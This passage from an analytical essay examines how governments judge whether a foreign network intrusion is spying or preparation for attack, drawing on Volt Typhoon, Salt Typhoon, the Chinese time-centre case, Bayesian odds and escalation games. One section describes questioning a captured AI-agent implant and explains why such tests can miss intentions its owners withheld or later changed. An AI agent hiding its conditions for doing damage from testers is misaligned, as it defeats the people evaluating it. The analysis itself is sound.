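A Russian security officer who discovered the Dutch intrusion would probably have worried first about his colleagues, because photographs of intelligence officers are useful for exposing or recruiting them and aren't needed to write malware signatures. He would have had less reason to fear a military attack. Losing a hacking group's workspace would have disrupted some Russian espionage, whereas losing a command network could deprive Russia of control of its forces. The same reasoning would apply to the Chinese machines, unless they gave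 the NSA a way into more important systems.

Buchanan anticipates the objection that only the most sophisticated states can defend themselves like this. He replies that other states probably need intrusions more than the United States does. American agencies collect enormous amounts of traffic from the internet's main routers with the help of telecommunications companies, and few governments can match that. The Dutch case is also relevant here, because the Netherlands is a small country and evidently found breaking in both possible and useful.

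### Defending forward

In these cases a government broke in to investigate a particular group, but since 2018 the United States has treated such work as continuous. In its cyber strategy that year, the Defense Department told its forces to "defend forward", which means disrupting malicious activity at its source before it reaches American networks. US Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations, calls its approach persistent engagement. It argued that adversaries were constantly operating against the United States below the threshold of armed conflict. General Paul Nakasone, then its commander, and his adviser Michael Sulmeyer wrote that the aim was "to prevent toeholds from turning into beachheads".

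The rules for approving operations changed too. Under Obama's directive, any cyber operation likely to have significant consequences needed the president's approval, even if its purpose was to collect intelligence or defend American computers. In 2018 Donald Trump signed a memorandum that gave military commanders more freedom. In Buchanan and Cunningham's view, the government gained speed by giving up some of the coordination that had helped it manage escalation.

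Attack preparation became easier in the same period. Vincent Stewart, a former deputy commander of Cyber Command, said that changes in legislation had freed the command to prepare the environment against "all of our peers and competitors". It had previously faced limits on doing so outside counterterrorism. In June 2019 the *New York Times* described more aggressive American preparations against the Russian power grid. A Russian engineer who found an American implant that summer could not have inferred its purpose from US policy, because American forces were openly defending forward and reportedly also preparing attacks.

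Critics of persistent engagement argued that the threshold of armed conflict was less clear than Cyber Command supposed. Nakasone and Sulmeyer answered that reducing the risk of miscalculation was a critical part of planning. When Buchanan and Cunningham wrote in 2020, nobody had tested the approach in a crisis with a comparable power. They found that Chinese authors worried about American pre-emption and an arms race. Xi Jinping had described the target's difficulty in 2016, when he said that an intruder could stay hidden for years and China would not know "whether it was an enemy or a friend".

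The Defense Department kept the policy of defending forward in its 2023 cyber strategy. Cyber Command also runs "hunt forward" operations, in which its teams search a partner government's networks at that government's invitation and learn from the malicious code they find there. These operations expose the adversary's tools without breaking into its network, so it has no American intruder there to worry about.

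### How much of this needs an intrusion

In the roundtable by Nye and colleagues, Slayton quotes Buchanan's claim that "fully maximizing network security necessitates intrusion into the networks of other actors". As worded, this is hard to dispute, because almost any extra source of information improves defence a little. But no ministry fully maximises its security, so how much protection a government would lose by staying out of foreign networks matters more.

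A state that stayed out of foreign networks would lose relatively little protection against ordinary intrusions. Buchanan himself writes, as Slayton notes, that most successful intrusions exploit known flaws that defenders could in principle have patched. A Modern War Institute review of his book (2017) cites the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which exposed data on between nine and fourteen million government employees. The main causes were outdated systems and logins that required no second proof of identity. Better login security would probably have protected those files at least as well as spying on Chinese networks. Buchanan told Defense One that the United States would not need to break into Chinese networks if firewalls could stop every intrusion, though he thought such firewalls were a long way off.

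Governments can also learn a lot from internet traffic. Buchanan describes a Canadian system of more than 200 sensors around the world that tracks known threats and looks for new ones. The NSA intercepted emails in which people sent suspicious files to antivirus companies. This yielded about ten malicious files a day, according to Parsons, and the agency used them to write signatures for a US military network. It did not have to enter a foreign military's computers to get them.

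Private companies can sometimes identify the same hackers from the victims' side. *How the Infamous APT-1 Report Exposing China's PLA Hackers Came to Be* (Zetter) recounts how the security company Mandiant exposed a Chinese military group in February 2013. Mandiant has denied hacking the group's computers. *BYZANTINE CANDOR (U.s. Cyber Command)* (North-Best, 2021), a request for government records, treats this group as the one the NSA called BYZANTINE CANDOR. If that is right, Mandiant published its findings more than three years after the NSA entered the group's machines. Mandiant may have known much of it earlier, so the gap only roughly measures what the NSA gained from the intrusion. But Mandiant could not have gotten a list of future victims from its customers.

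Identifying the government behind an attack can be harder for a state that monitors only its own networks. The Modern War Institute review asks how the United States would have known, without an intrusion, that North Korea was behind the attack on Sony Pictures. *NSA Secretly Hijacked Existing Malware to Spy on N. Korea, Others* reports that the NSA had access to North Korean networks, partly because it had tapped into South Korea's espionage there. That access may have helped identify the attacker, but it did not prevent the damage to Sony's computers.

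Intrusion is hardest to replace when defenders want to know a capable adversary's plans before there are any victims, or want to be confident about who gave the orders. That is a smaller benefit than Buchanan's wording suggests, but his premise requires only that governments think breaking in is worthwhile. The American and Dutch operations show that some do.

Slayton also questions states' motives. She argues in the roundtable that they break in to make themselves safer in a much broader sense and to gain economic, political and military advantages. Stuxnet was meant to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, and Chinese industrial espionage serves China's economy and sometimes its military. Neither had much to do with protecting the intruder's networks. She also warns that officials who emphasise the advantages of offence are often asking for more money and authority, and that security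 companies profit from anxiety.

Buchanan's reply is mainly about the balance between offence and defence. He denies having said that offence has the advantage everywhere and argues, as Jervis did, that perceptions matter more than the facts. On the companies, he notes that competitors' analyses often agree and that many researchers have no profit motive. He does not really answer Slayton's point about motives, which the NSA's continued reading of the UN files supports. If purely defensive intrusions are rare, a target that suspects another motive will usually be right. The danger would then come mostly from governments mistaking ordinary spies for saboteurs.

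Lindsay finds the defensive incentive persuasive but draws a less alarming conclusion from it. When states keep breaking into one another's hacking units, a skilled attacker has to wonder whether the other side already knows the plan and has prepared for it. That doubt is one more reason to keep spying rather than attack.

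## What the owner of a network can learn from an intrusion

The technicians who found an eleven-month-old implant in their command network can usually work out some of what the intruders did. They may learn which machines the intruders visited, which files they opened and whether they went near equipment that does physical work. These traces may help the minister tell spying from attack preparation. American agencies have used such traces to conclude that one Chinese group was preparing attacks, and analysts have used them to conclude that another was spying.

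### Where the intruders went and what they took

Intruders can't easily disguise their choice of network, because they have to enter the one they want. A foreign ministry holds secrets and runs no machinery, so an intruder there is probably a spy. A small water company runs pumps and has few secrets that a foreign government would want, so espionage is less likely there but still possible. For example, the company may supply a naval base, and its records could show when the base is busy. The intruders may also want the company's computers only as a route into another network.

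Intruders who are preparing an attack can also break into networks that don't interest them, to make their real target less conspicuous. Each extra break-in increases their chance of being caught. A more common difficulty is that each owner sees only its own network. A government that finds the same intruder in forty water companies can see a pattern that no single company could have found alone.

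The owner can narrow the possibilities by looking at what the intruders searched for and copied. Diplomatic messages are mainly useful to a spy. A list of a power company's controllers, with the commands they accept, would help a saboteur, but it would also help a rival manufacturer or an analyst estimating how much electricity a country's arms factories can draw. Saboteurs also read ordinary email to learn about the staff, and they can copy a few thousand irrelevant messages to hide their purpose. Investigators sometimes know how much data left the network but not what it was, because intruders often encrypt files before taking them out. Stolen passwords are the least informative, because spies and saboteurs both need them.

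### Approaches to industrial controls

An intruder who moves towards industrial control systems gives the owner more reason to fear an attack. Assante and Lee (2015), in *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, adapted the seven-stage sequence of Hutchins and colleagues to such systems and divided an attack on them into two stages. In Stage 1 the attackers break in, explore the network and copy data, which Assante and Lee say people would traditionally call espionage. In Stage 2 the attackers use what they have learned to develop, test and deliver an attack on that particular plant.

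A spy has no use for Stage 2, so its first steps would reveal the intruder's purpose, but the network's owner is unlikely to see them. Assante and Lee expect attackers to develop the attack elsewhere, using stolen data. Only brazen intruders with a low opinion of the plant's operators would experiment on live equipment. The attackers then test their work on similar machines, which they may have to buy. An intelligence service might notice an unusual purchase of turbine controllers, but the plant's engineers would not. Development and testing can take a long time, during which the owner can't tell whether the intruder is preparing an attack or has lost interest.

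Havex, a spying program adapted for industrial networks, shows how long the uncertainty can last. Its users gathered information from thousands of sites around the world for at least three years. They sent malicious emails, infected the websites of companies that supply control equipment, and offered doctored copies of those companies' software for download. Once inside a network, the program looked for control equipment and reported what it found. Assante and Lee called Havex a successful Stage 1 operation and knew of no evidence of Stage 2.

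The security company Symantec called this campaign Dragonfly, which is also one of the names for the group whose infrastructure CERT Polska found in the attack on Polish energy sites in December 2025. Security companies don't always use the same name for the same people. If Dragonfly means the same group in both cases, the group collected information about control systems for more than a decade before anyone publicly connected it with destruction. In 2015, the evidence supported both the view that Havex was for spying and the view that it was for preparing attacks.

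Intruders who stay away from the controls may still be preparing an attack. Assante and Lee point out that business networks hold a lot of information about the industrial process, and intruders can steal project files from a supplier instead. Conversely, some intruders reach the controls without looking for them, because the owner has put everything on one network.

Small tests of whether the intruder can disrupt equipment would be more telling. The owner might see a circuit breaker open and close for no apparent reason, or a controller restart after someone logs in to it. Such a test would show a saboteur that a command works but would be of little use to a spy. However, a spy can also cause an outage by accident. Assante and Lee warn that merely scanning a control network for connected devices may interrupt its communications or make communication cards fail. They consider accidental outages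 a significant risk for governments because the target may think them deliberate. Equipment also breaks down on its own, and a careful attacker leaves no such signs because they have tested their commands elsewhere.

### What the implants can do

Destructive code is the clearest sign of an attacker's purpose that technicians are likely to find. A program that sends commands to a particular make of circuit breaker has no plausible use in espionage. Such code can still mislead the owner about who is responsible, because hackers reuse one another's tools and a third state could plant code to start a quarrel.

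The absence of destructive code is much less informative, because intruders can replace a spying payload later, as Lin noted. In Assante and Lee's account, the first version of Stuxnet in Iran's enrichment plant may have contained nothing designed for industrial equipment. A later version, which contained the attack, moved through the network, found the older copies and updated them.

Intruders can also work with hardly any implants. They log in with stolen passwords and use the administration tools already on the target's machines, a practice called living off the land. Technicians then have no foreign program to examine, only logs of an administrator's account doing routine work, and the intruders may have deleted those logs.

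### How long access lasted and when activity rose

An intruder's actions are more useful evidence of purpose than the length of the access, because spies and saboteurs can both be patient. A spy may keep a good source for years, but normally takes something. An intruder who returns every few months only to check that the passwords still work appears to be saving the access for later. The owner may not be able to reconstruct this pattern, though. Many organisations keep logs for only a few months, so the oldest surviving trace often dates from well after the break-in.

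A sudden rise in activity is harder to interpret. Attackers would check and extend their access before a war, but spies are also busiest then, because their governments want to know what the other side will do. A state that had broken in for defence would be looking for warnings at the same time. Part of the apparent rise may also come from defenders searching harder and finding more. Lohn observes that levels of alert today often depend more on political tension than on technical indicators. An attacker who knows this can keep to the same quiet schedule until the day of the attack.

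### Volt Typhoon

The best-documented judgement of this kind concerns Volt Typhoon, a group that the United States attributes to the Chinese state. In February 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA, the FBI and several partners issued the advisory *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*. The advisory reports confirmed intrusions at communications, energy, transport and water organisations on the American mainland and in US territories, including Guam. The American agencies judged that the group's choice of targets and pattern of behaviour did not fit traditional espionage. They had high confidence that the group was positioning itself in office networks so that it could move on to industrial equipment and disrupt it.

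The targets were odd for a spy, since some were small organisations that provide critical services to larger ones or to important places. Intruders looking for a way into the larger organisations might also choose such targets, so the agencies' case depends heavily on what the group did once it was inside.

The group obtained an administrator's password, copied the database of user accounts and passwords from a domain controller, explored the network, and then did almost nothing more. Private investigators had likewise seen it steal credentials and look around without taking other data. But it kept coming back to the same networks. At one organisation it probably copied the password database from three domain controllers over four years, and at another it did so twice in nine months. In some networks it had kept its access for at least five years.

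CISA and its partners also saw the group try to log in to industrial equipment with the manufacturers' default passwords. In one confirmed case, it reached a control system and could have moved to a second. Elsewhere, its access could have let it interfere with the cooling of server rooms or with energy and water controls.

The agencies' interpretation is more convincing than espionage, though espionage could explain some of the evidence. An intelligence service could, for instance, hold access to a port's network in reserve and use it to track military shipments once a war began. That would explain the long silence and the fresh passwords, but not the interest in default logins to industrial equipment. The group may also have stolen more than anyone noticed, since it selectively deleted logs. But it would have had to hide those thefts at one victim after another, and investigators did find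 the thefts of passwords.

Still, the agencies' evidence comes entirely from what Assante and Lee call Stage 1. The advisory describes no attack code written for a particular plant. This may not matter much for crude sabotage, because someone who can switch off the cooling in a server room has little more to develop. For a precise or lasting effect, the group would still have had considerable work to do, unless it had already done that work where the agencies could not see it.

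Public descriptions often go further than the evidence. Shortly before he became US national security adviser, Mike Waltz said that the intruders were "putting cyber time bombs on our infrastructure". Martin's commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, *Typhoons in Cyberspace*, refers to preparatory implants and repeats the phrase "digital booby traps". A time bomb would be destructive code waiting to go off, but the agencies found that the group rarely used malicious software after breaking in and relied on valid passwords to keep its access. Cartwright's lexicon allowed American forces to infer hostile intent from the technical attributes of code, but the intruders left hardly any code in these networks to judge.

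Preparation also does not mean that an attack is coming. In *A Tale of Two Typhoons*, Lonergan and Poznansky (2025) describe Volt Typhoon as a capability that China holds in reserve and is unlikely to use outside a crisis or war with the United States. They recall that in 2018 the US government accused Russia of entering American energy, nuclear, water and aviation networks, among others. As far as they could tell in February 2025, Russia had not used that access for an attack, even after it invaded Ukraine, when many people expected it to.

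### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon, another Chinese operation, broke into some of the largest American telephone companies, including Verizon and AT&T. According to Lonergan and Poznansky, it gave China an unprecedented amount of detailed information, and the hackers reportedly gained access to the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance, then president-elect and vice president-elect. Lonergan and Poznansky regard this as classic espionage on a breathtaking scale. They complain that American policymakers treat the two operations as one problem, partly because Microsoft gave them similar names.

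The operations also shared some techniques, including living off the land, so an investigator who looked only at how the intruders moved through networks would have had trouble telling them apart. Their types of target overlapped too, since Volt Typhoon had also entered communications companies. The clearest difference was how the intruders used their access. Salt Typhoon's operators collected information that a government would want immediately, while Volt Typhoon's mostly made sure they could get back in.

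Martin also attributes Salt Typhoon to a state intelligence service and Volt Typhoon to the cyber unit of the Chinese military. Knowing which organization is behind an intrusion gives the target useful but limited evidence of its purpose, because the same group can do both spying and sabotage, as Sandworm has.

An intruder with deep access to a telephone company's network may be able to interrupt calls as well as listen to them, so strong evidence of espionage does not rule out a later attack.

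### What Chinese officials said

Chinese officials used to deny responsibility for Volt Typhoon and blame the campaign on a criminal outfit, according to the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*, a summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting. That explanation fits the evidence poorly, because criminals would be unlikely to keep returning to a water company's network for years without stealing anything they could sell or demanding a ransom.

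At a secret meeting in Geneva in December 2024, the Chinese delegation reportedly linked the intrusions to growing American support for Taiwan. *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the *Journal*'s account, in which a former US official called the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous". Most of the Americans in the room took them as a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan.

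If the Americans understood the remarks correctly, they support the interpretation from ten months earlier, because a government would not warn a rival about Taiwan by mentioning an operation that only spied on its water utilities. But the account comes only from unnamed American officials and depends on how they interpreted vague words. A government also has a reason to let a rival overestimate its capabilities. The remarks are better evidence that China wanted the United States to worry than of what the intruders could have done.

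### The National Time Service Center

China made a similar accusation against the United States in October 2025, when its Ministry of State Security said that the NSA had broken into the National Time Service Center in Xi'an. The centre generates and broadcasts China's official time, and communications, finance, electricity, transport and defence all depend on that time. According to CGTN's *China reports seizing solid evidence of US NSA cyber intrusion* (2025), the intruders had also tried to enter a ground-based timing system and plant the means to paralyse or destroy it. Fortune (2025) reported the ministry's warning that damage to the centre could have disrupted networks, banking and power.

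CNCERT, China's national computer emergency response team, published a technical analysis, which appears in Huanqiu's *铁证如山!美方网攻我国授时中心过程公布*. It gives this sequence of events.

| Period | What CNCERT says the intruders did |
|---|---|
| March 2022 to April 2023 | Broke into more than ten devices, starting with staff phones of a foreign brand, and copied contacts, messages, photos and locations. A network administrator's phone yielded the login to an office computer. |
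| April to August 2023 | Logged in to that computer more than 80 times through anonymising servers and explored the centre's network. |
| August 2023 to March 2024 | Put an early version of a tunnelling tool on the administrator's computer and stole data. They had to switch off the antivirus software before each use. |
| March to April 2024 | Installed improved tools for lasting, hidden access, with more than 20 additional modules. |
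| May to July 2024 | Attacked a firewall and the server that checks users' logins, and stole data in June and July. |

The ministry's charge of planned sabotage goes well beyond what this record shows. CNCERT sorts the main tools into those for keeping a foothold, those for building hidden channels and those for stealing data. It describes the intruders' aim as long-term penetration and theft. It also mentions an attempt to attack the timing system, but its step-by-step account follows the intruders only as far as the firewall and the login server. The "42 types" of special weapons in Chinese press reports also include modules and malicious files.

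The published evidence looks more like espionage by the standard that the American agencies applied to Volt Typhoon. These intruders kept stealing data, whereas Volt Typhoon took little except passwords. The timing centre is also an obvious target for spies. The Record's *China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center* describes the ground-based system as essentially a backup to China's satellite navigation, and an American military planner would want to know how well Chinese forces could keep time if the satellites failed. The same knowledge would help someone planning to disable the backup, so Chinese officials had reason to be alarmed by the choice of target even if they had found no destructive tool.

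The attribution is also uncertain. CNCERT's main technical argument is that the data-stealing tool closely resembles DanderSpritz, an NSA hacking platform. The Chinese security company Antiy dates the platform's public leak to April 2017, and the *DanderSpritz* entry in Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software, lists public documentation from the following month. Other hackers could therefore have built on it, although they would have needed considerable skill to produce the tools CNCERT describes. An NSA official told The Record that the agency neither confirms nor denies such allegations. When the accusation appeared, no Chinese ally or private security company had backed it.

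The owner of a network can learn something from the timing of an intrusion about how the intruders hide and perhaps where they live, but hardly anything about what they want. CGTN reported that most of the attacks on the centre took place between midnight and dawn in Beijing, which is the afternoon in Washington. Those hours would suit an American office, but also anyone who wanted to work while the centre's staff were asleep. CNCERT gives an hour for two of the data thefts, and both began at nine in the morning. Volt Typhoon, by contrast, seems sometimes to have avoided using stolen passwords outside its victims' working hours, to avoid looking unusual.

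### Questioning a captured AI implant

So far, technicians have had to infer an intruder's purpose from files and logs. Lohn suggests that if an implant contained an AI agent that could decide for itself what to do next, defenders who captured it could question or test the agent. They could put a copy in a simulated network and watch whether it went for the email server or the circuit breakers. They could then change the circumstances, for example by letting it read reports that war had broken out, and see whether it began to destroy things. Taking ordinary malicious code apart shows what it can do, but tests on an agent could also show under what conditions it would choose to do damage.

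Test results can become outdated because the intruders may be able to update the agent. The ministry's technicians might run a thousand trials in which the captured copy never harms anything. If the intruders then send new instructions or a new model to the copy still running in the command network, the trials no longer show how that copy will behave. Lohn therefore expects such tests to be more useful after an attack, when investigators want to know what the agent was meant to do, than before one.

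Even without an update, a clean result would offer limited reassurance, because the technicians can test only the conditions they think of. The agent's owners may also have left their plans out of its instructions, intending to give the order later, in which case testing could not reveal them. Lohn notes that agents on a target's machines could be short of memory and computing power, and that intruders might run them on remote servers instead. Technicians who searched the network would then capture only a small program that relays commands, not the model itself.

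Tests would be most useful where the intruders can't easily reach their agent, such as in a network with no connection to the internet. An agent sent into such a network has to carry its instructions, so its behaviour in the laboratory is a better guide to what it will do. In a connected network, the technicians could cut the channel to stop the intruders from updating the agent. But the intruders would then know that someone had found them, and they might have a second way in.

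### How different the traces are

Spies and intruders preparing an attack use mostly the same techniques, such as stolen passwords, hidden channels and borrowed administration tools, but their intrusions as a whole are less alike. The combination of the target and what the intruders did there can be much more informative than the techniques. If intruders keep access to water companies for years, steal almost nothing and repeatedly try to reach the controls, that is strong evidence of preparation. It was strong enough for the American agencies to say so publicly, and whether their judgement was reasonable does not depend on an attack following.

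The choice of target is most useful as evidence when the network has little intelligence value. A military command network is full of secrets and is also one of the first things an enemy would want to disable, so the minister can infer almost nothing from the fact that it was targeted. Telephone companies and the timing centre pose the same problem to a lesser degree. The evidence is therefore weakest for some of the networks where a mistake would be most dangerous.

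Intruders can also learn from what investigators publish. Volt Typhoon's operators could tell from the advisory about them that they had revealed their purpose by stealing too little. They could easily copy a few thousand routine emails from every water company they enter, which would make it much harder for the next investigators to rule out espionage.

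## How the target weighs uncertain evidence

The minister whose technicians found the eleven-month-old implant has to combine their findings with what the government already believed about the intruder. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives a consistent way to do this. *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, an article by Zlotnick that the CIA released in 1994, describes research in which he and other analysts tried the rule on intelligence problems. He thought it might be especially useful for warning of war, where analysts weigh the hypothesis that an attack is imminent against the hypothesis that none is coming.

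### Updating the odds

If the minister thinks there is one chance in ten that the intruder is preparing an attack and nine in ten that it is spying, the odds of preparation are 1 to 9. When the technicians find something new, they ask how likely they would be to find it if the intruder were preparing an attack, and how likely if it were spying. The first figure divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule then says:

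odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

In Zlotnick's example, a foreign army moves troops to a border, and an analyst judges this twice as likely if war is imminent as if it is not, so the odds of war double. Evidence that is equally likely either way leaves the odds unchanged, however alarming it looks. Stolen passwords are almost as likely when an intruder is spying as when it is preparing an attack, so a minister who hears about them should suspect an attack about as much as before.

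Suppose the technicians discover that the intruder returns every few months only to check that its passwords still work, and they judge this four times as likely if the intruder is preparing an attack as if it is spying. If the minister initially puts the chance of preparation at 10% in peacetime, the evidence raises the odds from 1 to 9 to 4 to 9, or about 31%. If the minister starts at 40% in a crisis, the odds rise from 2 to 3 to 8 to 3, or about 73%. The minister would therefore consider preparation more likely than spying in a crisis but not in peacetime, even though the evidence is the same.

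In peacetime, 10 of 100 such intrusions would be attack preparation and 90 would be spying. If the sign appears in 40% of the preparation cases and 10% of the spying cases, technicians will see it 13 times, 4 times in preparation cases and 9 times in spying cases.

Analysts can multiply the ratios for several signs only if each sign adds new information. Two independent signs, each with a ratio of four, would raise the peacetime figure to 64%. But an intruder who copies a plant's wiring diagrams will probably also copy its list of controllers, whatever the purpose, so the second discovery should barely raise the figure above 31%.

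Zlotnick also found that evidence tends to become less informative as a crisis peaks. Suppose a large country has threatened a small neighbour for weeks and then moves troops to the border. By then the only plausible alternative to invasion is heavy pressure just short of it. Troop movements are about equally likely under both, so the ratio is close to 1. A burst of intruder activity in a command network would be similarly weak evidence of attack preparation, because spies are also busiest in a crisis. The minister's conclusion would then rest almost entirely on prior suspicion.

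### When force looks worthwhile

Whether a 31% chance of attack justifies force depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let C be the harm from using force against a mere spy, and L the harm from failing to stop a real attack. If p is the probability of an attack, the expected harm is (1 − p) × C from using force and p × L from holding back. Force looks worthwhile when p × L is larger, which happens when p exceeds C/(C + L).

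| | Before the sign | After the sign | Force if L equals C (threshold 50%) | Force if L is three times C (threshold 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Peacetime** | 10% | 31% | No | Yes, after the sign |
| **Crisis** | 40% | 73% | Yes, after the sign | Yes, even before the sign |

In the last case, the minister would have reason to use force on finding any intruder, even before anyone had read the logs. Only evidence more than twice as likely to come from a spy as from an intruder preparing an attack would bring the probability below the threshold.

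These figures make force look more attractive than it usually would be. C includes the risk of starting a war over espionage, so for most networks C is probably much larger than L. If C is nine times L, the threshold is 90%, which is higher than even the crisis figure.

The example also assumes that preparation always leads to an attack. A state may hold its access in reserve, as China probably does with the access Volt Typhoon has gained. If only half of prepared attacks go ahead, the crisis figure of 73% becomes a 36% chance of attack.

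Finally, force may not work, because a missile fired at the hackers' offices does not remove their implant. If force would stop only half of the attacks, L counts for half as much, and a threshold of 25% rises to 40%.

### Throwing the intruder out

The ministry does not need to know an intruder's purpose to remove it. After a Russian intrusion into Pentagon systems in 2015, Ash Carter, then US secretary of defense, said that having anyone inside American networks could not be good, "whatever their motivation", according to *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*. Lohn argues that defenders have to repel both spies and attackers, so the distinction may matter less to technicians than to strategists and diplomats.

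Eviction also weakens the case for force. Suppose L is three times C and evicting the intruder would cut the expected loss by 90%. The threshold for force then rises from 25% to about 77%, above the 73% the minister reached in the crisis. In peacetime, when the ministry has time to clean its network, an ambiguous intrusion is therefore mainly a problem for those deciding on a political or military response.

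Defenders may not have time to remove an intruder during a crisis. Buchanan and Cunningham point out that expelling an intruder and thoroughly decontaminating a network is slow, and that defenders may already have tried and failed in peacetime. The armed forces may also need the command network too badly to let anyone take it down for cleaning. Even without a crisis, a security team may want to watch the intruder for a while to find all its ways in, but the longer the team watches, the more it relies on the assumption that the intruder is spying rather than preparing an attack.

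### Where the starting odds could come from

A real minister would have trouble finding better starting figures than the invented 10% and 40%. The obvious source is the record of past operations. *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, a Cato Institute paper by Valeriano and Jensen, counts 272 documented cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. It classes 148 as espionage, 89 as disruption, such as denial-of-service attacks and defaced websites, and 35 as degradation, meaning efforts to damage or destroy part of the target's networks or operations. A 2022 edition of the dataset, described in the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, has 433 incidents up to 2020, of which 61% are espionage, 28% disruption and just under 11% degradation.

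Disruption often requires no intrusion, so an analyst might leave it out and compare the 35 cases of degradation with the 148 of espionage. Degradation then has a starting probability of 19%, and a sign with a ratio of four would raise it to 49%. If C equals L, the threshold for force is 50%, so the result falls just short. Two more cases of degradation would bring it to exactly 50%. The paper's text gives degradation a slightly larger share than its chart does, and that difference alone would push the result over the threshold.

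Nobody should base a decision on such a figure, because it does not measure the share of intrusions that are attack preparation. None of the three categories covers preparation, so an unused foothold would either be missing from the data or be recorded as espionage. The University of Maryland's *Cyber Events Database Codebook* (2026) has the same gap, since it sorts motives into protest, sabotage, espionage and financial gain.

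The dataset also covers only operations that became public, and Valeriano and Jensen expect that there were countless others. The count probably overstates the attackers' share because a blackout is harder to hide than skilled spying. But undetected preparation for attacks would make the count understate that share, and nobody knows which effect is larger. One operation in the count may also include thousands of separate incidents.

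The minister would do better to start from the record of the group behind the intrusion, if the technicians can identify it, and from the state of relations with the group's government. Intelligence about that government's plans would be more useful still, though getting it might require a defensive intrusion.

Officials who cannot agree on a starting probability that an intruder is preparing an attack can work backwards from the threshold for using force. If a sign is four times as likely under attack preparation as under espionage, and the threshold is 50%, force looks worthwhile if the starting probability was above 20%. With a threshold of 25%, it need only have been above about 8%. Officials can then debate whether their starting probability was above or below that figure, which is easier than agreeing on an exact number.

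### When the intruder's government is also afraid

The calculation so far treats the intruder's plans as fixed. But the intruder's government is also judging the target, and each side's fear can feed the other's. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, model this as a game between two states that each choose a peaceful or a hostile action. A "bad" state is always hostile. A "normal" state prefers peace if it can count on it, and has these payoffs:

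| | Other state is peaceful | Other state is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| **Peaceful** | 1 | −l |
| **Hostile** | g | 0 |

Here l is greater than 0 and g is less than 1. If normal opponents are peaceful, a normal state does best to be peaceful as long as the probability that its opponent is bad is at most (1 − g)/(1 − g + l). This is the earlier threshold with C = 1 − g, which is what a state gives up by being hostile to a peaceful opponent, and L = l, which is what it loses by being peaceful towards a hostile one.

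In the game, peace also requires trust on both sides. Suppose everyone knows that the first state is normal, but it seriously doubts that the second is. The first state will act with hostility, and the second, expecting this, will do the same even if it is normal too. Even a ministry that was certain it had found a spy could therefore have reason to strike if it thought the spy's government was about to attack out of fear.

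In another version of the game, one state moves first and the other sees only an imperfect sign of that move. Hostile moves always look hostile, but some peaceful ones do too. If a quarter of peaceful moves look hostile, the likelihood ratio is four, and the model gives the same 31% and 73% as the invented example.

Better evidence can make this game more dangerous. Suppose the target starts with a 10% belief that an intruder is preparing an attack, and uses force once that belief passes 25%. If 40% of spies look like attackers, the sign is too weak to justify force. If better methods cut that share to 30%, the sign becomes just strong enough, and the target uses force against 30% of the spies it finds. Further improvement reduces the number of mistakes again. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note this effect and credit it to the political scientist James Fearon, but it appears only for some values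 of the costs and starting beliefs.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky built on work by Andrew Kydd, who showed in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) that an arms build-up can rationally increase a rival's fear, without any psychological bias. Kydd later argued that tragic spirals between two states that want only security should be a small share of conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that this may not hold if the states meet repeatedly and neither knows how the other has read its actions. Two normal states can then get stuck in permanent conflict even if misreadings are very rare. If both could see each misreading, they would eventually recover.

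Network intrusions fit the more dangerous case. A government seldom knows that a target has found its implant, let alone how the target interpreted it, so a hostile response will seem unprovoked. Acemoglu and Wolitzky speculate that misperception may be more common in covert and cyber operations.

### What the calculation leaves out

The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) points out that people do not naturally reason by the rules of probability and are overconfident in their judgements. Buchanan and Cunningham expect leaders in a crisis to assume the worst about an intrusion they cannot classify. Leaders who do this in effect set the probability of attack at 100%, so no technical finding can change their conclusion.

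Prior beliefs can also affect how officials judge the evidence, so that they count those beliefs twice. Zlotnick gives the example of Cuban refugees who reported seeing missiles near Havana in 1962. An analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never do anything so foolish would also have doubted the refugees. An official who is sure that an intruder is only spying may likewise blame an unexplained power cut on faulty equipment.

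Buchanan and Cunningham cite the political scientist Rose McDermott, who argues that anger makes people readier to take risks and fear makes them more cautious, so not all emotions make the use of force more likely. Surprise may make people more likely to think an act was deliberate.

Knowledge is also unevenly spread within a government. The specialists who could say how often spies leave a particular trace may be absent when senior officials consider using force. Those officials may understand cyber operations mainly through analogies. For example, Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, described fairly low-level operations against the Islamic State as "dropping cyberbombs".

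A calculation that considers only espionage and attack preparation divides all the probability between them, even if both are wrong. During an intrusion in 1998, General John Campbell of the Joint Staff worried that an intruder who disabled one part of the logistics system could delay a deployment. He was right about the danger, but the intruders were teenagers, not spies or soldiers.

Even a correct judgment about an intruder's purpose becomes less reliable with time. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders gave assurances that their military aid to Cuba was defensive. Zlotnick observes that no analyst would treat such a statement as binding forever, because governments change their minds and evidence about their policy loses value as time passes. An intruder can also change how it uses its access to a network, with just as little outward sign. If the minister rightly concludes in March that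 the intruder is a spy, and the implant is still there when a crisis begins in June, the technicians have to investigate again. The minister then needs to know how likely the intruder is to attack before anyone can remove the implant, and the March evidence is of little help in judging that.

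## Whether mistaken readings lead to the use of force

Leaders may misread an intrusion and still not respond with force. If that is how they usually behave, the last step of Buchanan's argument, from misreading to force, fails. There are few historical cases to test this. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) found no political crisis between the United States and either China or Russia since those countries acquired cyber capabilities in the mid-2000s. It therefore set out how leaders might respond to finding an intruder during a crisis, then searched American and Chinese documents for signs of which response was likely.

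### Four ways a government might respond

Buchanan and Cunningham count both cyber and physical attacks as force. A government might use force to strike before the adversary does, to make use of a compromised military system while it still works, to warn the intruder off, or to destroy the units behind the intrusion.

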